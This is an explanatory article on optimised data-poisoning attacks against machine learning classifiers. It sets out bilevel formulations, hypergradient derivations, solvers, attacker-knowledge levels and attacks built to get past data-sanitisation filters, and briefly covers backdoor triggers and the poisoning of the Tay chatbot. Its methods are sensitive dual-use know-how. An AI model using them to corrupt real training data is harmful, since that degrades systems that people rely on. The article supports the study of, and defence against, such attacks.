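# Data poisoning by bilevel optimisation, and how it depends on the attacker's validation data

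## The attacker, the victim and the datasets involved

In data poisoning, an attacker plants corrupted examples in the data that a victim will use to train a model. The trained model then makes more mistakes, or particular mistakes that the attacker wanted. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), the first known poisoning attack was in 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008.

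Early attackers used hand-made tricks. Later researchers treated the choice of corrupted examples as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker looks for the points to plant that most raise the trained model's error on data the attacker has set aside. Such an attack uses both the victim's data and the attacker's own, and the damage appears on a third set, the data the model processes in use.

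### Training as minimising a loss

In supervised learning the training data are pairs: an input x, such as the pixels of an image, and a label y, such as "cat". A model is a function from inputs to predictions. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ; a neural network can have billions of them. A loss function ℓ scores a single prediction, with a low score for a prediction close to the true label. Averaging the scores over a dataset D of n pairs gives

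L(θ; D) = (1/n) · [ℓ(θ; x₁, y₁) + … + ℓ(θ; xₙ, yₙ)].

Training is the search for a θ that makes this average small on the training set. Textbooks such as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) call this empirical risk minimisation.

Training usually minimises the loss L by gradient descent. The gradient of L is the list of its derivatives, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. The training program repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ; D), where η is the step size. An attacker can also use gradients, by calculating how the victim's final model would change if one planted point moved slightly.

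The victim minimises the training loss in order to get a low loss on examples the model has not seen. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) defines this target as the expected loss under a fixed but unknown distribution, from which the training pairs are independent samples. The distribution represents the process that produces the examples, including how often each kind occurs. One example is the mix of mail that reaches a particular company's server.

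Developers cannot compute the expected loss directly, so they estimate it by dividing their data. They fit θ on the training set and compare candidate models and settings on a validation set, which is not used for fitting. They use the test set only at the end, for a final estimate, which is reliable only if the test examples resemble those the model will meet in use. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, uses the term "stationarity" for the assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution, which a poisoner deliberately violates.

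### What counts as poisoning

NIST separates attacks at the training stage from attacks at the deployment stage, when the model is in use. The best-known deployment-stage attack is evasion, in which the attacker alters the input but not the model. For example, a spammer might misspell telltale words to get a message past a trained filter. The 2008 poisoning attack took place at the training stage. Its designers put many words from ordinary correspondence into messages that the filter would train on as spam, so that it later gave legitimate mail higher spam scores.

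Outsiders can corrupt training data passively or actively. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes the passive route, in which the attacker puts corrupted data on the web and waits for a harvesting bot to collect it. In the active route, the attacker sends samples straight to a service that learns from its users, such as a chatbot or a spam filter. The usual example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company shut down after 16 hours because users had taught it to post racist remarks.

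Studies differ in what they let the attacker do with this access. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, distinguish injecting new points from perturbing existing ones. Injection adds poison points to a clean training set and leaves the clean points unchanged. Perturbation requires the ability to rewrite the victim's own records, which Lu and colleagues consider less realistic because the attacker would have to breach the database. Perturbation makes more sense when the data's owner does it to publish images that are useless for training. Such owners often alter the entire dataset, whereas an attacker who injects points can never control all of it.

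For injection, the natural measure of the attacker's strength is the poisoning fraction, the number of poison points divided by the number of clean training points. Lu and colleagues use 3 per cent by default, or 1,260 poison images for a clean training set of 42,000. Others divide by the size of the combined set, and the difference between the two figures grows with the fraction. Adding 50 poison points to 50 clean ones gives 100 per cent by the first definition and 50 per cent by the second. Studies also differ in how much control the attacker has over labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker controls the inputs but their labels must look correct, as happens when the victim's staff or an antivirus engine assigns the labels.

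Attackers also differ in their goals. An indiscriminate attack is meant to raise the model's error across everything it is used for. NIST calls this an "availability" attack, because a model that errs everywhere is effectively unavailable. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants errors on chosen examples or a chosen subgroup, and usually wants the model to behave normally otherwise so that nobody notices. A backdoor attack ties the error to a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. The victim's model learns to associate the patch with a label the attacker chose, and later misclassifies any image that carries it. The attacker therefore needs some control over inputs after training as well as before.

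The data an attacker needs depends on which of these aims they have. An attacker who wants one particular photograph misclassified may already have it, and can optimise directly against it. An indiscriminate attacker wants to degrade the model's performance on unseen examples, and needs a sample that represents them. Attacks on a subgroup fall between the two, since the attacker has some members of the group and hopes that the effect carries over to the others.

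### Four datasets that papers often run together

An optimised attack involves up to four bodies of data.

The *clean training set* is the victim's training data before any corruption. The victim trains on these points and the poison together.

An attacker who cannot see the victim's clean training set uses *surrogate data* in its place. The attacker trains a stand-in model on the surrogate data, designs poison that damages this model, and hopes that the same poison will damage the victim's model.

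The *attacker's validation set* consists of untouched examples on which the attacker measures the damage while adjusting the poison. The name invites confusion with the developer's validation set described above. A developer uses such a set to make a model better, while the attacker uses one to make somebody else's model worse, and the victim need never have seen it. (A victim may also keep a trusted validation set as a defence, which is a different thing again.)

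*Deployment data* are the examples the finished model receives in use, and they follow the deployment distribution. Experiments use a test set in their place.

The field's notation partly distinguishes these datasets. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers, uses separate symbols for clean training, poison, validation and test samples. It also explains why an attacker who tunes poison on validation data should be judged on separate test data. The attacker typically cannot control the exact inputs that will arrive later, such as the lighting in a camera image, so the attack has to generalise, much as an ordinary model does.

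In their experiments, Lu and colleagues split the standard training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into a clean training set of 42,000 images and an attacker's validation set of 18,000. The test set is MNIST's usual 10,000 images. All three sets come from the same benchmark, so they resemble each other, and the experiments cannot show how much of the attack's success depends on that resemblance. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) formulates the problem for an attacker who has only surrogate data. The attacker splits this data into two disjoint parts, a training set for the stand-in model and a validation set for measuring the damage. If the surrogate source is unlike the victim's, neither part will represent the victim's data well.

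### Who sees which data

The attacker's knowledge determines which of the four datasets are involved. Lu and colleagues sort indiscriminate attacks into three levels. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the training data, the test data, the victim's type of model and the training procedure. A training-only attacker has all of this except the test data. A training-data-only attacker has only the training data and is limited to crude methods such as flipping labels. Lu and colleagues study the training-only case, arguing that test data are often proprietary and that attacks using training data alone tend to fail against deep networks.

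None of these levels covers an attacker who cannot see the training data. The term for that case in the literature is limited knowledge. In the version with surrogate data, Muñoz-González and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the victim's input representation and learning algorithm but has to collect other data from similar sources. They also describe the reverse case, in which the attacker has the training data, perhaps because it is public, but must guess the algorithm.

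| | Perfect knowledge | Training-only knowledge | Limited knowledge with surrogate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training set | Attacker has it | Attacker has it | Out of sight |
| Surrogate data | No need for any | No need for any | Attacker collects them |
| Attacker's validation set | Could be the test data themselves | Usually a part held back from the clean training data | A part held back from the surrogate data |
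| Deployment data | Attacker has the test set | Out of sight | Out of sight |
| Model and training procedure | Attacker knows both | Attacker knows both | Attacker usually knows the algorithm, but not the trained parameters |

Papers differ in what they mean by "perfect knowledge". Lu and colleagues include the test data, while Muñoz-González and colleagues list the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters, but do not mention test data. Many papers instead describe attacks as white-box, gray-box or black-box, for full, partial and minimal knowledge. These terms combine knowledge of the model with knowledge of the data, so readers may learn little from them about which data the attacker holds. Researchers study the white-box case mainly to measure defences against a worst case.

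Most authors make limited knowledge less of a handicap through an assumption about the surrogate data. Biggio and Roli have the attacker collect them from a similar source, "ideally" one with the same underlying distribution as the victim's. *Is feature selection secure against training data poisoning?* (2018) also uses the word "ideally", and suggests that an attacker of malware detectors could gather samples through honeypots, decoy machines set up to attract malicious software. Other papers drop this qualification. In *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning* (2022) the attacker has a "shadow dataset" from the same distribution as the victim's clean data, and *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) makes an equivalent assumption. NIST lists access to identically distributed data among the common assumptions for gray-box attacks. An attacker with this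 access lacks the victim's particular examples but can sample freely from the process that produced them, which for many purposes is nearly as good.

The spam filter example shows what happens without that access. According to Goldblum and colleagues, an attacker who has a sample of the victim's legitimate mail can copy its word frequencies and craft poison that is hard to detect. Without the sample, the attacker can still use a general dictionary of words that tend to occur in mail, but the attack is less targeted.

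### A learner small enough to solve by hand

A very simple learner illustrates all this with exact numbers. Its data are single numbers without labels, its only parameter θ is an estimate of their mean, and its loss on a point x is ½(θ − x)². The derivative of that loss with respect to θ is θ − x, and its average over a dataset is θ minus the dataset's mean. This average is zero exactly when θ equals the mean, so training the learner amounts to computing the mean of its training data.

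Let the clean training set have 96 points with mean 0, and let the attacker inject 4 poison points, a poisoning fraction of 4/96 or about 4.2 per cent. Each poison point must lie between −10 and 10; one can picture a filter that throws away anything more extreme. The clean points sum to zero, so the victim ends up with

θ = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) / 100,

where p₁ to p₄ are the poison points. With all four at 10 the estimate is 0.4, and with all four at −10 it is −0.4. Nothing the attacker can do takes it outside that range. Without the filter there would be no limit at all, since a single poison point at one million would drag the estimate to around ten thousand.

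The example resembles some real anomaly detectors for computer networks, which raise an alarm when new traffic lies too far from the average of past traffic. Biggio and Roli count attacks on such centroid detectors among the earliest work on poisoning. The toy learner is easier to analyse than a neural network because it has one parameter and one best solution, which a formula gives directly.

The loss of an estimate θ on any other dataset, with mean m and variance s², is ½(θ − m)² + ½s². The attacker cannot affect the second term. For this learner, each of the four datasets therefore matters only through its mean, and the attacker chooses only how far to move θ and in which direction. The attacker bases this choice on the mean of the validation set, but the victim's loss in deployment depends on how far θ is from the mean of the deployment data, which may differ from the validation mean.

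The same gap exists for larger models, and it can arise in more ways. The attacker's surrogate data may differ from the clean training set, in which case the poison affects the victim's model differently from the attacker's surrogate model. The attacker's validation set may differ from the deployment data, so that the attacker maximises damage on the wrong data. The victim's clean training set may also be a poor sample of the deployment data. Some attackers use no validation set and maximise the victim's training loss instead, which changes the attack's requirements. Which of these datasets must resemble each other for an optimised attack to work?

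## Poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another

The answer depends on where each dataset enters the attacker's calculation. To compare two candidate sets of poison, the attacker has to work out what the victim would learn from each. Write D_train for the clean training set, D_p for the poison points and D_val for the attacker's validation set. The attacker's problem is to

maximise L(θ*; D_val) over the choice of D_p,

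where θ* minimises L(θ; D_train ∪ D_p) over θ.

The first line is the outer objective, the trained model's loss on the attacker's validation set. The second line is the inner problem, ordinary training on the clean and poison points together. This is called a bilevel problem because one of its constraints is itself an optimisation problem. The attacker usually faces simpler constraints as well, such as a fixed number of poison points, pixel values between 0 and 1, and often labels fixed in advance. A targeted attacker keeps the inner problem but changes the outer objective to reward errors on the chosen examples.

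### The attacker moves first

Lu and colleagues treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, an economic model from 1934 in which a leader acts first and a follower then makes the best available response. The attacker leads by committing to a set of poison points, and the victim follows by training. The victim need not know about the game, since training already minimises the victim's own loss on whatever data arrived, and the attacker has the advantage of being able to predict this response.

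The victim wants a low loss on D_train ∪ D_p, and the attacker wants a high loss on D_val. Because these losses are different quantities, the game is not zero-sum, and a given set of poison points can satisfy both players. Lu and colleagues also study the game with the defender moving first, and report that the order of moves significantly affects the results.

The formula is ambiguous when training has several equally good solutions. In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, Solla and Royset (2026) adopt the "optimistic" convention, under which the leader gets whichever of the follower's best responses suits the leader most. In poisoning, this means assuming that training reaches whichever of the equally good solutions most helps the attacker. The assumption makes no difference for models with a single best solution. Neural networks, however, have many solutions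 of similar quality, and which one the victim reaches also depends on the random starting point and the order of the data.

### From one poison point to a general method

The first attack of this form was on support vector machines. These classifiers separate two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible, subject to a penalty, the hinge loss, for training points that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. Correctly classified points well outside the margin do not affect the boundary. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) asked where an attacker should place a single extra training point to do the most damage.

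The attacker copies a training point from one class, flips its label and then adjusts its position in rounds. In each round, the attacker computes how the hinge loss on the validation set would change if the poison point moved slightly, moves the point a short distance in the direction that most increases that loss, and retrains the classifier. The attack stops when the validation loss no longer rises appreciably.

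Computing that direction is the hard part, because moving the poisoning point changes the classifier. Biggio and colleagues derive the direction from the conditions that any optimal support vector machine satisfies. These conditions sort the training points into those on the margin, those violating it and those clear of it. While every point stays in its group, a tiny movement of the poisoning point changes the classifier smoothly, and a small system of linear equations gives the rate of change. The equations change when a point switches group. Biggio and colleagues could not easily tell how far they could move the poisoning point before that happened, so they used a small fixed step.

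Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of digits from MNIST, with 100 training images and 500 validation images. In their example runs, a single poison image, or 1 per cent of the training data, raised the classification error from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. In the test with sevens and ones, the attack straightened the bottom of a seven until it looked more like a one. Results varied a lot between random draws of the data, which they attribute to the small datasets.

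Their attacker knows the victim's training data and can draw a validation set from the same distribution. They concede that knowing the training data is generally unrealistic, and suggest that a real attacker could instead use a surrogate set from the same distribution. The earliest bilevel attack therefore assumed that all of the datasets came from the same distribution.

*Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) turned this into a general method. It covers any learner whose training problem is convex and sufficiently regular, provided the attacker changes continuous quantities such as input features. (A convex loss is bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is also a global one.) The attacker minimises the sum of a risk, which measures how far the learned model is from what the attacker wants, and an effort, which measures how much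 the data have changed. In this version, the attacker rewrites existing records instead of injecting new ones.

For the support vector machine and logistic regression, Mei and Zhu define the risk as the squared distance between the learned parameters and target parameters that the attacker has chosen. None of their experiments uses a validation loss as the risk. In one experiment, the attacker wants a spam filter to ignore the word "credit". To get the target parameters, Mei and Zhu copied a dataset of 4,601 emails, set the frequency of "credit" to zero in every email and trained a filter on the copy. The optimised attack reached the target with an effort of 232, compared with 390 for substituting the altered copy. An attacker of this kind needs no validation set during the optimisation, but still needs representative data to choose a sensible target.

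In their linear regression example, the best attack depends heavily on how effort is defined. The data are the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000, and the attacker wants to hide the downward trend. The attack that takes the least effort spreads small alterations over many years if effort is the sum of squared changes, but alters a single year if effort is the sum of absolute changes.

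### Deriving the hypergradient

Both attacks rest on the same derivative, the hypergradient, which gives the effect of a poison point on the validation loss after the victim has retrained. The derivation is short. Take one poison point with input x and label y, and let N be the number of clean and poison points together. At the victim's optimum the gradient of the training loss is zero:

∇L(θ*; D_train ∪ D_p) = 0.

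This equation must still hold after the attacker moves x by a small amount dx, since the victim trains to a new optimum. The movement changes the poison point's own contribution to the gradient, and the parameters shift by some dθ* to compensate. To first order the two effects cancel:

H · dθ* + (1/N) · (∂²ℓ/∂θ∂x) · dx = 0.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. It measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as θ moves away from the optimum. The matrix ∂²ℓ/∂θ∂x contains the mixed second derivatives of the poison point's loss ℓ(θ; x, y), with one row for each parameter and one column for each input feature. It measures how a change in the input alters the point's pull on the parameters. Solving for the shift gives

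dθ*/dx = −(1/N) · H⁻¹ · ∂²ℓ/∂θ∂x.

The last step is the chain rule. Let g_val be the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the parameters, taken at θ*. Then the hypergradient is

dL(θ*; D_val)/dx = −(1/N) · g_valᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∂²ℓ/∂θ∂x.

The superscript T turns g_val into a row, so the product has one entry per feature of x. The attacker adds a small multiple of this row to x, moves any feature that has left its permitted range back to the nearest limit, and repeats. The factor 1/N scales the step without changing its direction, and many authors leave it out.

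The result is easy to check for the learner that estimates a mean. Its Hessian is 1, the mixed derivative is −1 and N is 100. If the validation mean is m, then g_val is θ − m and the hypergradient is (θ − m)/100. When the estimate is above the validation mean, the attacker should therefore raise the poison points, which pushes the estimate further away. The divisor of 100 agrees with the earlier formula for θ, in which raising one poison point by 1 raises the estimate by 0.01.

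The validation data enter the hypergradient only through g_val. Two validation sets that give the same g_val lead to the same move, even if their examples differ. If their gradients differ only in length, only the speed of the attack changes. In the one-parameter example, the attacker goes in the right direction whenever the validation mean and the deployment mean lie on the same side of the current estimate, even if they are far apart. With millions of parameters, the validation and deployment gradients can disagree in many more ways. They must also roughly agree throughout the attack, because each move changes θ* and therefore g_val.

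The clean training set, or the surrogate data used in its place, enters the formula through θ* and H. The deployment distribution does not appear in the formula, so the attacker has to assume that g_val resembles the gradient that deployment data would have given.

### Computing it for larger models

The formula requires a smooth training loss, an invertible Hessian and a model trained to its optimum. It also requires a lot of computation. The Hessian of a model with a million parameters has a trillion entries, so storing it is impractical and inverting it is even harder.

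Attackers usually avoid forming the inverse by solving the linear system H·v = g_val for the vector v, then multiplying vᵀ by each poison point's mixed derivative. The same v works for every poison point. Iterative methods such as conjugate gradient can solve the system using only products of H with vectors, and software can compute each product with about as much computation as a gradient, without writing H out. *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction* (Grazzi, Pontil and Salzo, 2023) analyses this approach when both the training problem and the linear system are solved only approximately. Its guarantees require each training step to be a contraction, meaning that it brings any two settings of the parameters closer together. Gradient descent with small steps is a contraction if the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount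 everywhere.

Many bilevel algorithms save time with a warm start, in which each round of training begins from the parameters found in the previous round. Grazzi and colleagues prove that a method without warm starts can match the best known sample requirements. However, warm starts could plausibly help in their poisoning experiment, because a small change to the poison usually changes the victim's model only a little.

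#### Differentiating through the training steps

In a second approach, the attacker simulates a limited number of gradient descent steps instead of training to the optimum, and treats the final parameters as a function of the poison. Each step is differentiable, so the attacker can apply the chain rule from the last step back to the first to get the derivative of the validation loss with respect to the poison. This extends back-propagation, the procedure that computes gradients in a neural network, to the whole training run.

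Muñoz-González and colleagues introduced this approach to poisoning in 2017 as "back-gradient" optimisation. Their implementation saves memory by running the descent steps in reverse to recover the parameters, rather than storing them at every step. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) applies the same kind of truncated differentiation to regression, where the attacker optimises the labels of the poison points as well as their features.

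Cutting the simulation short introduces an error of a predictable kind. Near the optimum the Hessian hardly changes from one step to the next, and differentiating through K steps of size η amounts to replacing H⁻¹ with

η · [I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + … + (I − ηH)ᴷ⁻¹],

where I is the identity matrix. In a direction where the training loss has curvature h, this captures a share 1 − (1 − ηh)ᴷ of the model's true response. With η = 0.1 and 50 steps, the share is 99.5 per cent for a curvature of 1, but only about 5 per cent for a curvature of 0.01. The attacker thus underestimates how far the victim's model will move in flat directions, where real training carries on slowly for a long time. If the victim also stops training early, the error matters less.

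#### Updating the attacker and the model together

Retraining the model after every change to the poison points is slow, but the simplest form of alternating updates does not work. In that scheme, the attacker takes a step to increase the validation loss, then the model takes a step to decrease the training loss. The poison points do not appear in L(θ; D_val), so the attacker's gradient is zero when θ is held fixed.

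Lu and colleagues correct this by using total gradient descent ascent, which gives the attacker the total derivative, including the effect of the poison on θ. The method uses the hypergradient formula above, but evaluates it at the model's current parameters instead of at a fully trained θ*. This avoids repeated training, but the formula is exact only at an optimum, and the attacker still has to solve a linear system with the Hessian. Lu and colleagues save further time by training a separate network to output the poison points, which lets the attacker produce tens of thousands of coordinated points at once, whereas most earlier attacks made them one by one.

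Solving the linear system remains the bottleneck. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026) replaces the Hessian with Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC), an approximation that optimisers already use to speed up training. KFAC treats each layer of a network separately and represents its curvature as a product of two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block of the Hessian has a trillion entries, while the two factors have a million each. Inverting the factors takes little compute and directly gives the inverse of their product.

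Liao and colleagues first measured the error in the inverse on linear regression problems with 100 data points. With 10 parameters, ten iterations of conjugate gradient gave a relative error of 0.06 per cent, compared with 0.76 per cent for KFAC. With 500 parameters, conjugate gradient's error rose to 7.8 per cent, while KFAC's stayed at 0.76 per cent. Treating the Hessian as the identity matrix, a common shortcut, gave an error of 49 per cent. The comparison favours KFAC, because for linear regression its structure matches the Hessian exactly.

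The poisoning results are better evidence. With a poisoning fraction of 3 per cent, total gradient descent ascent took 0.7 hours to lower the accuracy of logistic regression on MNIST by 2.8 percentage points, from 92.3 per cent. Replacing the original Hessian computation with KFAC increased the drop to 5.4 points and cut the time to 0.4 hours. KFAC also strengthened the attack on two small neural networks, and the longest run fell from 21.5 hours to 6.2. Liao and colleagues also compared these results with a value-function method, which avoids second derivatives by requiring that the model's training loss be no higher than the lowest achievable. It was as fast as KFAC but lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by only 2.2 points.

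#### Losses with kinks

None of this deals properly with the problem that Biggio and colleagues met in 2012, which is that the hinge loss has no second derivatives at its kink. For convex training problems of this type, Solla and Royset add a small penalty on the squared size of the parameters, which makes the best solution unique, and smooth the kinked part of the loss. The hypergradient then exists almost everywhere. Since a single gradient close to a kink can be misleading, their algorithm combines gradients from several nearby points. They prove that as these two changes shrink towards zero, the solutions approach stationary points of the original problem, provided that the original problem behaves well near the limit.

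### Replacing training with its optimality conditions

If the victim's loss L is convex, the trained model's parameters are exactly those that satisfy ∇L = 0. The attacker can then replace the inner minimisation with this equation as a constraint, and search over the poison and the parameters together. Mei and Zhu used this substitution to derive their gradients. It also lets the attacker pass the whole problem to a general-purpose solver, including one that looks for a global optimum.

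Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, make this substitution for a victim who trains with a penalty on large coefficients. The penalty guarantees a single best solution, so the substitution is exact. The constraint is still non-convex because it contains the sigmoid function, which turns a score into a probability, and products of unknowns, since the poison's features multiply the model's coefficients. Costa and colleagues replace the sigmoid equations with one convex inequality and change variables so that the products are the only remaining source of non-convexity. They also derive limits on the size of every unknown in these products, which a global solver needs.

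In their version, the attacker maximises the loss on the clean training data, D_train. D_train therefore also serves as the validation set, so the two cannot differ. The attacker still needs D_train to represent the deployment distribution.

### Local solutions and the worst case

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* notes that the bilevel problem is generally non-convex even when the victim's training is convex. Suppose, for example, that the victim uses the mean estimator and the attacker's validation mean is 0.1. Apart from a constant, the validation loss is ½(θ − 0.1)², and the attacker can put θ anywhere from −0.4 to 0.4. This loss is convex in θ, but the attacker maximises it, so each end of the range is a local maximum. The loss is 0.045 at θ = 0.4 and 0.125 at θ = −0.4.

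Which end of the range a gradient method reaches depends on where it starts. If the four poison points start with an average above 2.5, θ is above 0.1, the hypergradient is positive and all four points climb to 10. No small move can then improve the attack. The loss has risen by 0.04 from its clean value of 0.005, but it would have risen by 0.12 at the other end. If the points start with an average of exactly 2.5, the hypergradient is zero and the search does not move, even though this is the least harmful poison possible.

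Larger models have more places where the attack can get stuck, and with a deep network the training problem is non-convex as well as the attacker's. Biggio and colleagues warn that a poison point that starts too close to the boundary of its assigned class can end up outside the margin, where it has no influence on the classifier and the attack stalls. Mei and Zhu point out that bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves all of them efficiently. The guarantees of Grazzi and colleagues and of Solla and Royset therefore concern stationary points, where the hypergradient is zero or close to it, and do not ensure that the attack does the greatest possible damage.

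A local solution still gives a lower bound on the worst-case damage, because training the victim's model on the poison measures damage that an attacker with the same access could do. It is not an upper bound, so an attack that achieves little does not show that the model is robust.

Finding an upper bound on the damage requires a different kind of search. Costa and colleagues used a solver that repeatedly divides the space of possible attacks and calculates a limit on the damage in each part. They ran four variants on eight datasets with poisoning fractions of 5, 10, 15 and 20 per cent, for a total of 128 runs of up to an hour each. The solver did not prove in any run that it had found the best attack. The gap between the best known attack and the upper bound ranged from 4.2 to 78.3 per cent of the attack's value for the new formulation, and reached 227 per cent for the direct formulation.

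On a breast cancer dataset with a poisoning fraction of 20 per cent, for instance, the best attack found gave a total loss of 78.8 and the upper limit was 134.1, so the worst case lies between them. The different variants often arrived at nearly the same best attack, which suggests that it may be close to optimal, but the solver could not show this. The problems are small, with at most 58 features including a constant, and this method is still far from certifying worst cases for neural networks.

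Local attacks on the same datasets took less than a second on average, except on the largest dataset, and many were effective. At a poisoning fraction of 5 per cent, test accuracy fell by 26 percentage points on a spam dataset and 13 on a banknote dataset, but only 1.4 on the breast cancer data. On the spam dataset, raising the fraction to 20 per cent increased the attacker's objective from about 908 to 998 but barely changed the drop in accuracy. The loss that an attacker maximises is related to the errors that a victim notices, but it can rise with little change in those errors, even when all the data come from one source.

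Reported damage also depends on the solver. When Liao and colleagues changed only the method of computing the hypergradient, the damage to logistic regression nearly doubled. So if an attack is weaker when the attacker has unrepresentative validation data, the data may be responsible, or the solver may have found a poorer local solution.

### Whether a cheap heuristic would do as well

In *The Hammer and the Nut* (2021), Cinà, Vascon and colleagues questioned whether bilevel optimisation justifies the computation it requires when the victim is a linear classifier. Their alternative, BetaPoisoning, does not model the victim's training. It uses the attacker's validation set to estimate where examples of one class are densest, and places poison points there with the label of another class. The two classes then overlap, and no straight boundary can separate them. To speed up the search, the method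 builds each poison point as a weighted combination of a few real examples. On MNIST, it needed to optimise only 15 weights instead of 784 pixel values.

They compared BetaPoisoning with bilevel attacks on support vector machines and logistic regression, using pairs of classes from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. BetaPoisoning did about as much damage as the bilevel attacks, and sometimes more when the victim's model was weakly regularised. It was also much faster, generating 100 poison points for MNIST in about 11 seconds, while the bilevel attacks took 123 to 168 seconds for support vector machines and 261 to 460 seconds for logistic regression. The widest gap was on CIFAR-10, where one bilevel attack on logistic regression took 4.7 hours and BetaPoisoning took 9 seconds.

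The objection is sound for an attacker who controls plenty of data and wants to damage an undefended linear classifier. Liao and colleagues report a similar result outside linear models. A simple non-bilevel method was faster and more effective than their KFAC solver for a data owner who wants to alter an entire image set to make it useless for training.

The result is less informative about the bilevel problem itself. Any poison that BetaPoisoning produces within the attacker's limits is also a candidate solution of the bilevel problem, so the true optimum must give at least as high a validation loss. If BetaPoisoning does more damage than a bilevel attack, either the bilevel search stopped at a weak local solution or the validation loss was a poor guide to test accuracy. In Cinà and colleagues' own two-dimensional example, the best region for the attacker lies far from the region their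 heuristic selects. Their experiment compares the heuristic with the bilevel solvers of the time, and solvers have improved since.

The amount of poison probably helped too. Cinà and colleagues report their run times for a training set with 100 poison points and 400 clean ones. Poison makes up 20 per cent of that set, but the poisoning fraction is 25 per cent because it is measured against the clean points alone. With that much poison, a crude attack can be enough. At 3 per cent, Liao and colleagues found that flipping labels lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 1.5 points, compared with 5.4 for their optimised attack. This comparison is only suggestive, because label flipping is a weaker heuristic than BetaPoisoning.

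Attackers have a stronger reason to optimise when the victim filters the training data. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied victims who remove suspicious points before training, such as points that lie far from the centre of their class or that a model fits badly. None of the existing attacks they tested got past these filters. An optimised attack can include the filter's rules as constraints, so that the search considers only poison that the filter will keep. With 3 per cent poison, such attacks raised the error of a spam classifier from 3 to 24 per cent despite the filters, although the attacker could see the test set. BetaPoisoning puts points in the middle of the wrong class, and these filters are designed to remove such points, but Cinà and colleagues did not test it against any filter of this kind.

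The attacker still needs representative data with this heuristic. BetaPoisoning needs neither the clean training set nor the victim's model, but it uses the attacker's validation set to locate the dense region of a class. If that set comes from a different source than the victim's data, the poison may land where the victim has few points to misclassify.

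## Replacing the validation loss with the training loss

Most of the work in the bilevel problem goes into computing how a poison point affects a loss that does not contain it. An attacker can avoid this work by maximising the same loss that the victim minimises, which is the training loss on clean and poison data together. The problem then no longer involves the validation set. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) proposed this saddle-point reduction as a way to put an upper bound on the damage any attack could do. The same three researchers turned it into a stronger attack a year later, in the work on filtered training data described above.

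### From two losses to one

ε is the poisoning fraction, and F is the constraint set, which contains every point the attacker may plant. F can be a range of pixel values or the set of points a victim's data filter would keep.

The argument begins by assuming that the validation loss is close to the loss on the clean training set:

L(θ; D_val) ≈ L(θ; D_train).

It then uses the fact that common loss functions are never negative, so that including the poison can only increase the total:

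L(θ; D_train) ≤ L(θ; D_train) + ε · L(θ; D_p) = (1 + ε) · L(θ; D_train ∪ D_p).

The factor 1 + ε appears because L is an average and the combined set has 1 + ε times as many points as the clean one. An attacker who accepts both steps can

maximise, over D_p inside F, the minimum over θ of L(θ; D_train ∪ D_p).

Finally, if the loss is convex in θ, the maximum and the minimum can change places. For a fixed θ, the attacker would put all the poison wherever the loss is highest, so only one worst point matters at a time. Up to the factor 1 + ε, the problem becomes

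minimise, over θ, L(θ; D_train) + ε · (the highest ℓ(θ; x, y) of any point in F).

Using the same function for both objectives also simplifies the derivative. A poison point now affects the outer objective in two ways, through its own loss and through the trained parameters θ*. The effect through θ* vanishes to first order because the gradient of the training loss with respect to the parameters is zero at its minimum. The derivative is therefore (1/N) · ∂ℓ(θ*; x, y)/∂x, which involves no Hessian or validation gradient.

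This derivative can point in a very different direction from the hypergradient. For the learner that estimates a mean, the hypergradient is (θ − m)/100 for all four poison points, where m is the validation mean, so the points move together. The new derivative is (p − θ)/100 for a poison point at p, which pushes each point away from the current estimate θ, whichever side the point is on.

### The gradient algorithm

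The swapped problem is convex in θ, because the maximum of convex functions is convex. This holds for any F, even a discrete set such as integer word counts. Steinhardt and colleagues solve the problem in rounds. In each round, the attacker finds the point in F with the highest loss under the current model and adds it to the poison set. The attacker then takes a small gradient step on θ to reduce the clean loss plus ε times that point's loss. The attack ends when the poison set reaches its permitted size.

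For a linear support vector machine or logistic regression, the point with the highest loss is the one that the model places furthest on the wrong side of the boundary. The attacker finds it by minimising a linear function over F once for each label, which standard solvers do quickly when F is convex. They never have to retrain the victim's model to the optimum or solve a linear system with its Hessian.

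Swapping the maximum and the minimum can raise the value of the problem but never lower it. For the mean estimator, if all four poison points must lie at the same place, the highest combined loss is 1.92 and the swapped problem gives 2.00, both leaving out the clean points' own variance. The attacker can close this gap by splitting the poison between −10 and 10.

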